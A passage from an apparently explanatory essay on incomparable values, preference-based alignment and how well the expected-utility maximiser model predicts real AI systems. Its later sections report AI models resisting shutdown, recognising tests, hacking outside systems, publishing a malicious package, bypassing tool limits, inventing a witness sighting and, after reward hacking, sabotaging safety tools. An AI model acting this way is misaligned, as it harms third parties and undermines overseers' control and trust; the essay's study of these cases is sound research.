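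Critics offer a simpler explanation, that one dessert may be better but the diner is unsure which. Suppose the diner thinks the sorbet could be anything from 10 units better than the pie to 10 units worse. Adding cream worth 1 unit to the pie shifts that range to between 9 units better and 11 units worse, which leaves the diner about as unsure as before.

Chang answers that the diner's own judgement largely settles what tastes better to the diner, so the diner has little left to find out. The same goes for a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache, and can't say that either would hurt less overall. For choices that depend on more than the chooser's own experience, Chang requires only enough certainty to act on. A commuter can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off without going back to check, and someone choosing a career can be sure enough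 that neither option is better. This answer is strong for desserts but weaker for careers, where much that the chooser doesn't know could make one option better.

Other critics base their objections on language. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so that in hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that the way comparative words work in natural language rules out incomparability.

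A forecaster can partly sidestep the dispute, because the explanations suggest different behaviour. An uncertain maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected value. If its estimates for the sorbet and the pie are exactly equal, adding one unit of cream to the pie makes it choose the pie. If they are unequal, it already had a preference. An agent that treats the two as on a par may still choose either one after the cream is added. So an agent that notices a small improvement to one option but remains willing to choose either is not behaving like an uncertain maximiser, whether or not the desserts really are on a par.

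Gambles make such an agent harder to predict. The encyclopedia describes a puzzle from Caspar Hare, in which A and B are on a par and a small improvement to either does not change that. A coin decides what each of two gambles pays:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A, slightly improved | B, slightly improved |
| Second gamble | B | A |

The first gamble looks better, because it gives the same chances of A and B with something added. But however the coin lands, its prize is not better than the second gamble's. Hare argues for taking the first gamble, though someone who compares the prizes separately for heads and for tails has no reason to. So a forecaster who knows only that an agent treats A and B as on a par cannot predict which gamble it will take.

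An agent's past commitments matter too. Chang thinks that when the merits of the options don't settle a choice, people can create a further reason by committing to one option. Someone who commits to law over music then has a reason to stay in law that she did not have before. A forecaster who looked only at the merits of the two careers would miss that reason.

### What preference data leave out

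Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI alignment mostly treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for values. They call this approach preferentist. Many systems learn what people want from their choices, using a model in which the probability that someone chooses option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

EU(c) is the option's expected utility for that person, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. With β = 1, a person choosing between two options picks each half the time if they are equally good, and picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time if its expected utility is 1 unit higher.

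*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. If she would choose each half the time, the model treats the two as equally good for her. If the salary abroad then rises by an amount worth 1 unit of utility, the model predicts that she will move with a probability of 73 per cent. But if she has no preference because freedom and security do not trade off for her at any fixed rate, the extra money may not make her any more likely to move. Her original choices could not have shown whether she considered the options equal or could not compare them. The paper adds that people who supply preference data generally have to pick one of the options and are not allowed to answer that they can't compare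 them.

Preference data also leave out people's reasons. Philosophers call "honest" and "cruel" thick concepts because they describe an act as well as judge it, whereas "preferred" only ranks it. Two patients may both prefer the blunter doctor, one because she values honesty and the other because blunt answers save time. A system that recorded only their choices would treat the patients alike until they chose differently, for example when an honest answer would take an hour.

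Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person deciding whether to emigrate would first judge each country separately for freedom and for security. She would then try to weigh freedom against security, which might succeed in some contexts and fail in others. Finally, she would decide using whatever ranking she had managed to form. They also propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

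Utility functions remain popular because they are compact. A list of comparisons between every possible pair of futures would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. One proposed replacement gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. But Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) argues that ranges cannot represent options on a par, so critics of utility functions disagree about what should replace them.

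In the main follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. They want "thick models of value" that keep the original wish recognisable. For example, an assistant asked about health might find out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They say these models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

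In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) reviews some evidence for the criticism. In a study of two decision-making experiments, about half of the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference, which supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view of people. Li also cites research in which language models' answers showed a coherent, human-like structure of values only when the prompt described a person to imitate. This suggests that models trained on preferences may not have acquired stable values, thick or thin.

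Some writers think that incommensurable values limit what AI systems can do. McCay, in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, suggests that a system unable to resolve conflicts between such values rationally would be "super-ish" instead of superintelligent. A reader replied that almost every action trades one such value against another, so an agent that took incommensurability seriously could never act. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists the options for handling these conflicts and finds all of them unsatisfactory: assuming an exchange rate between the values, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a person every time.

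Choosing arbitrarily may be less of a failure than this suggests. The encyclopedia credits Amartya Sen with the view that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, which would let an agent take either of two incommensurable options. Chang would have machines stop at hard choices and wait for a human decision. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that Chang does not say which machines should do this. A chatbot discussing someone's career can easily hand the question back, but a self-driving car in traffic cannot. This matters for forecasting because two agents with the same incomplete ranking of options may behave differently, with one waiting for a human and the other picking an option itself.

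### The case for measuring anyway

The flaws of particular metrics are a poor reason to rely on unaided judgement, which has often done worse. By December 2005, well before the 2008 financial crisis, American subprime mortgages issued six months earlier had unusually high delinquency rates. Before the 2016 US presidential election, most polls showed a close race while most pundits dismissed Donald Trump's chances. Defenders of measurement in AI safety expect it to work in the same way for risks that now seem speculative. Researchers can measure how often AI systems fool hurried overseers, and whether this gets worse as the systems improve, even though they cannot yet observe a system that fools every careful overseer.

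Forecasters can use measurements not only to extend a trend but also to learn that a smooth trend may not continue. For example, researchers have found neural networks that suddenly began to generalise correctly after many training steps, and agents that abruptly began to exploit flaws in their rewards.

People picked out the mortgage and poll examples afterwards, so we can't use them to estimate how often measurements raise false alarms. But the examples are consistent with Goodhart's law, which applies when people select or reward for the number itself. In both cases the numbers were useful as evidence about something else.

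Many philosophers of science think a good measure can also reflect what people care about, provided that scientists consult the people affected when making choices that depend on values. Ohnesorge (2025) doubts this in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, based on the history of earthquake measurement.

Early scales measured intensity, which is how strongly an earthquake affects a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Residents sent in reports, and the resulting maps showed where it was dangerous to build. But intensity was not a true quantity. Nobody could say whether the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from level 7 to level 9. In 1935 Charles Richter published a different kind of scale, which gives each earthquake a single magnitude:

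M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d))

A is the largest swing on a seismogram at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the swing that a standard shock would cause at that distance. A swing 1,000 times the standard one gives a magnitude of 3. A later scale, by Keiiti Aki, measures what happened at the fault, using the area that slipped, how far it slipped and how rigid the rock was. These scales let scientists compare earthquakes anywhere and helped them learn about the Earth's interior.

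Seismologists worked on intensity for about a century without producing a true quantity. To make progress, they had to change what an earthquake's "size" meant and leave residents' concerns out of the design. Ohnesorge concludes that scientists will often have to choose between measuring well and measuring what the affected people value.

The new earthquake magnitudes were of little use for mapping hazards, because they gave one number for a whole earthquake and residents needed to know about the shaking in their own town. In this century seismologists had to revive intensity scales based on personal reports. This is only one case, and we can't know whether another route would have worked. But it shows that a measure can be scientifically sound and still not help people answer the question they started with. Similarly, a forecaster could have a precise measure of an AI agent's skill and still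 know little about what the agent will do with that skill.

### Forecasting agents that respond to more than scores

Two applicants must choose between a law school ranked 10th and one ranked 30th with a good programme in immigration law. The first cares only about rank. The second, adapted from one of Nguyen's examples, wants to be an activist for immigration reform and cares about rank only because it brings influence. Until now, both may have always preferred the higher-ranked school because the schools they compared differed in little else. A forecaster who models both as maximisers of rank would then fit all their past choices but wrongly predict that the second applicant will choose the school ranked 10th.

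Forecasts about AI agents can fail in the same way. If training has given an agent some regard for honesty as well as for finishing tasks, a forecaster who models only its task scores will overestimate what it will do for a higher score. The forecaster could also underestimate what an agent will do for its developer, if the agent has picked up a loyalty that nobody thought to measure. In both cases the forecaster's model can fit everything observed so far. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that, for language models, the true test of a utility function is whether it predicts preferences in new cases, not whether it fits a fixed set of stated ones.

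A forecaster can't just add unmeasured values to the model whenever a prediction fails, because a model that can explain every failure predicts nothing. The added value has to make an observable difference. Suppose an agent refuses to lie for a reward of 10. If it weighs honesty against reward, some larger reward should change its answer, but if it treats lying as out of the question, it should also refuse at 100 and at 1,000. A forecaster who has seen it refuse only at 10 can't yet tell which is true.

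## How well has the model predicted the behaviour of real AI systems?

Omohundro and Bostrom made their forecasts before anyone had built an AI system that could act on open-ended instructions. Such systems are now widely used, so researchers can compare their behaviour with what the maximiser model predicts. But a correct prediction is only weak evidence for the model if rival theories would have made the same prediction. One rival extends Bostrom's idea of inheritance, which he discussed only for copies of human brains. It holds that a language model learns from human writing how various kinds of character speak and act, that later training settles which of them it usually plays, and that its behaviour follows from that character. Another rival theory is that AI systems are incoherent and their failures serve no goal.

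### What each predictor expects

| | Maximiser | Learned character | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between outcomes | Fit one utility function, and fit it better as systems become more capable | Resemble people's choices, including their known inconsistencies | Often go round in circles |
| The same task, run many times | Fails in the same direction each time | Fails in the same way until something changes the role | Fails differently each time |
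| More training by reward | More deception, resource-gathering and self-protection | Depends on which character the training strengthens | No steady trend |
| An obstacle to an assigned task | Gets round it whenever that pays | Does what the character would do, which may be to stop and ask | Sometimes gets round it and sometimes doesn't, for no clear reason |

These predictions overlap, since a learned character may be a good planner and a maximiser may find it useful to play a character. Two of them are also easy to make fit a system's behaviour after the fact. As Shah pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the maximiser model needs a guess about what the system wants. For a system trained on tasks, the natural guess is that it wants to succeed at its current task. The character theory has the same weakness, because fiction contains so many kinds of character that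 someone can always find one that fits. It becomes testable when a forecaster names the character beforehand, or a cue that should change the behaviour.

### Do language models' preferences fit a utility function?

The most direct test of the maximiser model is to ask systems what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

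P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1 and y averages 0, and each σ² is 1/2, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, compared with a quarter if answers were picked by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its prizes. They came closer to rating intermediate situations by where those situations were likely to lead, as an agent that values means for the sake of ends would. Shah's objection has little force here, because the researchers assigned utilities only to the outcomes described and tested them on choices left out of the fitting.

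The result is strong evidence against the view that models' stated preferences are incoherent, but it is less clear how far it supports the maximiser model. The models could answer only A or B, so they could not indicate that two outcomes were not comparable. The method also averages over the two orders in which each pair of outcomes is presented. A model that always answers A therefore chooses each outcome half the time, which the method records as indifference.

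Critics have also asked what the fitted utilities predict beyond the kind of question used to fit them, and *Incoherent Values?* treats this as the real test. Mazeika and colleagues began testing it with open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but predictions based on the utilities would still have been wrong in more than a third of cases.

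The content of the preferences fits a learned character rather well. Different models' utilities became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. Larger models also discounted delayed money more as people do. People often discount hyperbolically, so that the value of a sum falls steeply over the first few months and slowly after that. For example, if an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the delay in months, it makes these choices:

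| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 six months later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 today or $1,500 in 6 months | 1,000 | 938 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in 24 months or $1,500 in 30 months | 294 | 375 | $1,500 |

GPT-4o's answers to questions about hypothetical money closely followed a hyperbolic discounting curve. An agent that discounts this way can plan to wait for $1,500 and then, two years later, take $1,000 instead. A maximiser with stable goals would not reverse its plan like this. Among the models whose answers gave any consistent curve, larger ones fit the hyperbolic curve better. This pattern is closer to human behaviour than to that of an ideal maximiser, although nobody observed a model actually reversing a plan.

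Preferences about power also help distinguish the two theories. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this did not change with size. Larger models tended to oppose coercive power more strongly, although a few capable ones did not. An agent that valued power only as a means would care whether it was coercive only if coercion was riskier, whereas an agent with a decent character would care about this for its own sake. One result supports the instrumental theory instead. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as the argument for goal preservation predicts, although most people would dislike that prospect too.

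### Are failures systematic or scattered?

Preferences on paper may not govern what a system does over hundreds of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A program that has to pass a single test, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, illustrates the measure they used for coding:

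| Coding agent | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes 3 times in 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Passes 7 times in 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |

High incoherence therefore does not mean that an agent makes many mistakes. The best agent in the table has the highest incoherence because its remaining failures are due to chance.

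The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer attempts at the same problem were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with almost the same accuracy, so the difficulty of long problems does not fully explain the rise.

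Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

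This is the best evidence for incoherence, and it is evidence against the view that today's systems relentlessly pursue a wrong goal. But a wrong answer to a physics question is weak evidence about motives. The tasks all had a clear target, and the researchers believe that the systems' training had rewarded roughly the right thing, so there was little chance to see a system pursue a wrong goal consistently.

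Variance also shrinks when a system can correct itself. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the best agent in the table, averaging ten results would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and the incoherence from 70 to 19 per cent. An agent usually cannot average its actions, since it may not be able to undo them, but it can notice a failed step and try another. An agent that succeeds at a task lasting many hours must do this often.

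### Does training by reward produce instrumental behaviour?

If training by reward turns language models into maximisers, signs of instrumental convergence should increase as that training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers, such as mathematical results or code, and rewards the correct ones.

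Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for behaviour such as self-replication, hiding unwanted actions and strategically appearing aligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as showing it.

| Stage of training | Responses that counted, out of 76 | Share |
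|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The maximiser model would have looked successful to a researcher who stopped at step 200, but not to one who tested only the first and last versions. Incoherence does not predict such a long decline either. In a larger model from the same family, the share also fell from 35.5 per cent after the example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end, though the researchers did not test the stages in between.

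Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour towards the reasoning that earns rewards. Getting a sum right gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. If they are right, a careful version of the maximiser model could still hold, in which agents seek power only when it helps with what they care about, but a forecaster would need to know what the training rewarded. The character theory can also explain the decline, if the final version treats each scenario as an exercise to solve rather than a drama to act out. Nobody predicted the rise and fall in advance, so neither theory deserves much credit for explaining it.

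The measurements are also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final version's responses but only 55 per cent of those from step 200, little better than the 50 per cent expected if both had guessed at random. The researchers capped responses at 1,024 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). If later versions reasoned at greater length before answering, the judges may have received less of their plans.

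The wording of some tasks strongly encourages the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics may disrupt, and the instructions invite it to describe any steps that people might not notice. A model trained on many thrillers could produce a sinister plan here without tending to do so in ordinary work. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 tasks as harmful in tone and found that differences in framing explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The fall in scores between versions also remained after they controlled for tone. Tone is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall, but this analysis can't show how the model would behave outside scenarios written to elicit the behaviour.

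### Why do some models protect themselves?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) and a separate set of Anthropic case studies describe tests in which models sometimes resisted shutdown or oversight. This seems to support the maximiser model, since survival is on every list of convergent goals. However, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and considers the problem solved in newer models (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

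If Anthropic is right, the behaviour came from a character the model was playing. All else being equal, the maximiser model predicts more self-protection from more capable successors, but Anthropic reports less. The two theories are not independent, because human writing about AI includes the forecasts of Omohundro and Bostrom as well as decades of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A system playing an AI from that writing may protect itself because the writers expected it to, even if it has no goal that its survival would serve. Observing self-protection in a language model therefore cannot confirm the reasoning behind the forecasts. A better test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included such stories.

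Good behaviour in a test also does not prove that a model has changed. Anthropic declined to publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios used to test Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the model's documentation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. A maximiser would behave well when it recognised a test, and so might a character who did not take an obvious fiction seriously.

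### Cases outside the laboratory

Incidents on the real internet avoid part of this problem, because their consequences were real even if the model thought otherwise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All began as tests of hacking skill in which the model had to find a piece of secret text, called a flag, on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it online. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

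The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. It needed an email address to create a PyPI account, and a phone number to register the email address, but the phone number cost money. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

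Without being asked, the AI system looked for money because money would help it get an email address, which would help it find the flag. This is much like the means-ends reasoning Omohundro described, which includes acquiring resources that belong to others. Incoherence cannot explain steps that fit together this well. In this case, the maximiser model was better than either rival at predicting what a capable system might do to finish a difficult task.

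The instrumental rationality model predicted behaviour beyond the task less well. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the AI models had goals other than finding the flag, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Some tried to stop. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An agent that wanted only to capture flags would not have looked for a way to give up. The incidents are evidence that these agents did not have more ambitious goals, or did not act on them. They do not count against the forecast that agents with such goals would seek lasting power, because a maximiser that cared about a single flag would have little use for it.

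### Beliefs that suit the task

The maximiser model assumes that an agent forms its beliefs from the evidence and then acts on them. Claude Mythos 5 did not fit this assumption well, because it kept writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic showed single pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

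Anthropic also re-ran the model from various points in the incident after editing what the model could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge more risk of harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account.

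The episode looks more like motivated reasoning, the human habit of believing whatever lets people finish what they have started, than like a maximiser using talk of simulation as a cover. There is some evidence of a cover, since the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it sounded. But an agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to stop even when it was certain that the damage was real. Motivated reasoning could come from human writing, which favours the character theory, or from rewards for finishing tasks. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during reward training, but these did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

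The other models differed in ways that a forecast based on how useful resources are would miss. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The character theory would explain this change by the model's role as a security tester, who would care about authorisation even though it made no difference to how useful the attack was for finding the flag.

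An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and had wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it immediately stopped the attack of its own accord. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack. The original ending was therefore largely luck, and someone who knew only that ending might have thought the model much safer than Mythos 5.

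Anthropic then built a similar exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. A maximiser facing the same choice should decide the same way every time unless it is indifferent. Long runs soon diverge, so the choices were not identical, but we would expect rates like these from a system in which several tendencies compete and small differences decide the outcome. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the exercise was a simulation, which it was, so the 30 per cent rate may not hold on the real internet.

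### Working round restrictions

In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access during a similar hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they could do if misused. AISI said that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but also that the agent showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Deception would support the maximiser model more than the four earlier incidents do. However, the same model stayed within bounds on the same assignment in the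 other 34 runs.

Smaller cases may be more informative about ordinary work, where nobody has told the system to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of their web tool. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents.

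The maximiser model predicts this pattern for an agent that wants only to finish its task. An impatient employee might do the same, so expecting it doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. Both theories therefore predict the pattern well, provided the character is resourceful and does not take rules very seriously.

A fourth kind of case is harder to explain as skilful planning. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police department's online form about a homicide and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody, and it left the name and contact fields blank. Inventing a sighting may have been a means of completing the form, if that was its aim. But the message resembles what a witness would write, which suggests that the model was continuing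 a familiar kind of text in a setting where the text had consequences.

We cannot tell from these reports how common such behaviour is. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of cases nor the share of runs in which they occurred. We do know the size of the search for hacking incidents. After finding the fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But most of those runs probably offered no opportunity for harm, so dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate how often the models would cause harm when they could.

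### Longer tasks and more training by reward

All of this evidence concerns systems at one stage of development, and there are reasons to expect later ones to fit the maximiser model better. Developers increasingly train agents by rewarding results on long tasks. This favours systems that plan far ahead and recover from their own mistakes, which would reduce the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured.

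If the rewards are slightly wrong, a system's remaining errors could become more systematic as it becomes more capable. Suppose a flawed reward pulls the system's average result away from the intended one by 0.3, so that bias² is 0.09 however capable the system is. With a variance of 0.21, variance makes up 70 per cent of the error. If greater skill reduces the variance to 0.01, it makes up only 10 per cent, and the system makes nearly the same mistake every time. Hägele and colleagues worry about this, and regard their results as a reason to work on faulty rewards.

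According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental Anthropic model trained in real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The behaviour emerged from reward hacking, or earning rewards by cheating instead of doing the task. One possible explanation is that the model had come to pursue reward for its own sake and did these things as a means to it. Another is that it had learned to act like a cheat, and cheats in human writing are usually dishonest in other ways too. If sabotage reduced the model's reward, it would stop under the first explanation but might continue under the second.

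The OLMo-3 result is only weak reassurance about such training, because its rewards came from problems with checkable answers, which money, accounts and influence don't help solve. Training an agent to run a business or manage a research project would reward it for acquiring all three. If instrumental behaviour still declined over a long period of that training, it would be strong evidence against the maximiser model.

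So far, the record of earlier versions has been at least as useful as any of the three theories. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that it had no dangerous coherent goals but was willing to misbehave to complete its tasks. That fairly describes what Mythos 5 later did on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) again named motivated reasoning and harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the problems to address. Forecasters could learn from the earlier model's record what kind of failure to expect from the next, but not how severe it would be. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's was possible.

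## Should reflection on values inform technical work on AI?

Developers, unlike forecasters, have to decide what to train an agent towards before they can see what training produces. Some researchers think this decision calls for reflection on values, meaning deliberate thought about what is worth wanting and why. Others prefer to keep such questions out of engineering, at least for now.

### Every training target contains a choice

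In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical question of how to make a system reliably do what it should and a normative question of what it should do. He doubts that researchers can answer the technical question first and add the values later, because the method of building a system affects which values it can hold. For example, a system that learns by maximising total reward is better suited to a morality that adds up benefits than to one built on rights that nobody may trade away.

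Even a routine decision about rewards can settle a moral question. Suppose a company is choosing how its chatbot should deliver bad medical news, and three groups of users rate each of two styles on a 10-point scale.

| Style | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gentle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rewarding the average rating in training will make the chatbot blunt, while rewarding the rating of the least satisfied group will make it gentle. Most engineers would probably choose the average without thinking about it, but that choice lets two groups' gains outweigh the third group's loss.

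Gabriel also distinguishes several meanings of the claim that AI should do what we want. It could follow our instructions, our intentions, the preferences our choices reveal, the preferences we would have if we were better informed, our interests, or our values. Someone who has been gambling online until three in the morning may tell an assistant to find another casino, intending to win back the night's losses, when it would be better for them to stop and go to sleep. A developer has to decide which of these the assistant will serve.

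Developers choose values even if they don't think about them. Whether thinking about them leads to better systems is a separate and partly empirical question.

### Do designers build agents in their own image?

The friend's worry that Carlsmith reports in the essay on attunement concerns designers who believe in the maximiser model. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. People who design agents tend to build them according to their own theory of what an agent is.
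2. Many AI designers think that every agent, themselves included, is a maximiser of arbitrary desires.
3. So they will tend to build maximisers of arbitrary desires.

C. S. Lewis expressed a similar fear in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses in *On the abolition of man*. Lewis imagined "conditioners", a small group able to fix the values of every later generation, who regard those values as one more part of nature to control. He compared them to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about, whereas an old bird teaching a young one to fly passes on something they both live by. Carlsmith observes that alignment work assumes something like conditioning is necessary, at least for artificial minds.

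Lewis thought that only an objective morality could bind both teacher and pupil, so his version depends on moral realism. The three-step argument doesn't require moral realism because it is a claim about how designers behave, which we can compare with what they have done.

The second premise is doubtful. People who wrote about maximisers were mostly describing agents they hoped nobody would build. The companies behind today's language models first trained networks to predict human text, a method that owes little to any theory of agency. They then added rewards for results, largely because customers want finished tasks. A designer who had never heard of expected utility would have the same commercial reason to do this. AI agents might therefore come to resemble maximisers even if no designer thought of people as maximisers.

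The first premise looks better, though the evidence comes from designers with a different theory. Anthropic's alignment team works on developing an "ideal persona" for Claude, according to the company's *Alignment* page. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). People who think of an AI system as a character have written training material about character. The worry is therefore a poor forecast for the field as a whole, but it gives designers a good reason to examine their own picture of agency, since that picture can end up in what they build.

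### Problems that are hard to state

Another argument for reflection concerns which problems researchers work on. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow deployment while it remained unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment without a solution. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent catastrophe and may make it more likely, because it brings deployment closer while the illegible problems remain.

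Suppose leaders will delay deploying AI for a solution to problem A, which they understand, but not for a solution to problem B, which they don't. A needs six more years of work and B needs eight, so leaders will deploy two years before B is solved. If extra researchers solve A in four years, leaders will deploy four years before B is solved. But if somebody explains B clearly enough, leaders will wait until it is solved too.

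Many of the problems listed in Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) are philosophical. One is that AI systems will need to be competent at philosophy, both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors once they are very powerful. Dai thinks this problem is neglected because it is still largely illegible.

Dai's case against working on legible problems assumes that leaders will delay deployment until those problems are solved. But a company in a race might deploy a system despite a danger it understood, and solving the legible problem would then make the system safer without bringing deployment forward. Legibility also comes in degrees, and people often learn to state a problem clearly by working on it. These objections weaken Dai's case, but they do much less to undermine the observation that attention goes to problems people can state, and questions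 about which values to aim for are harder to state than most.

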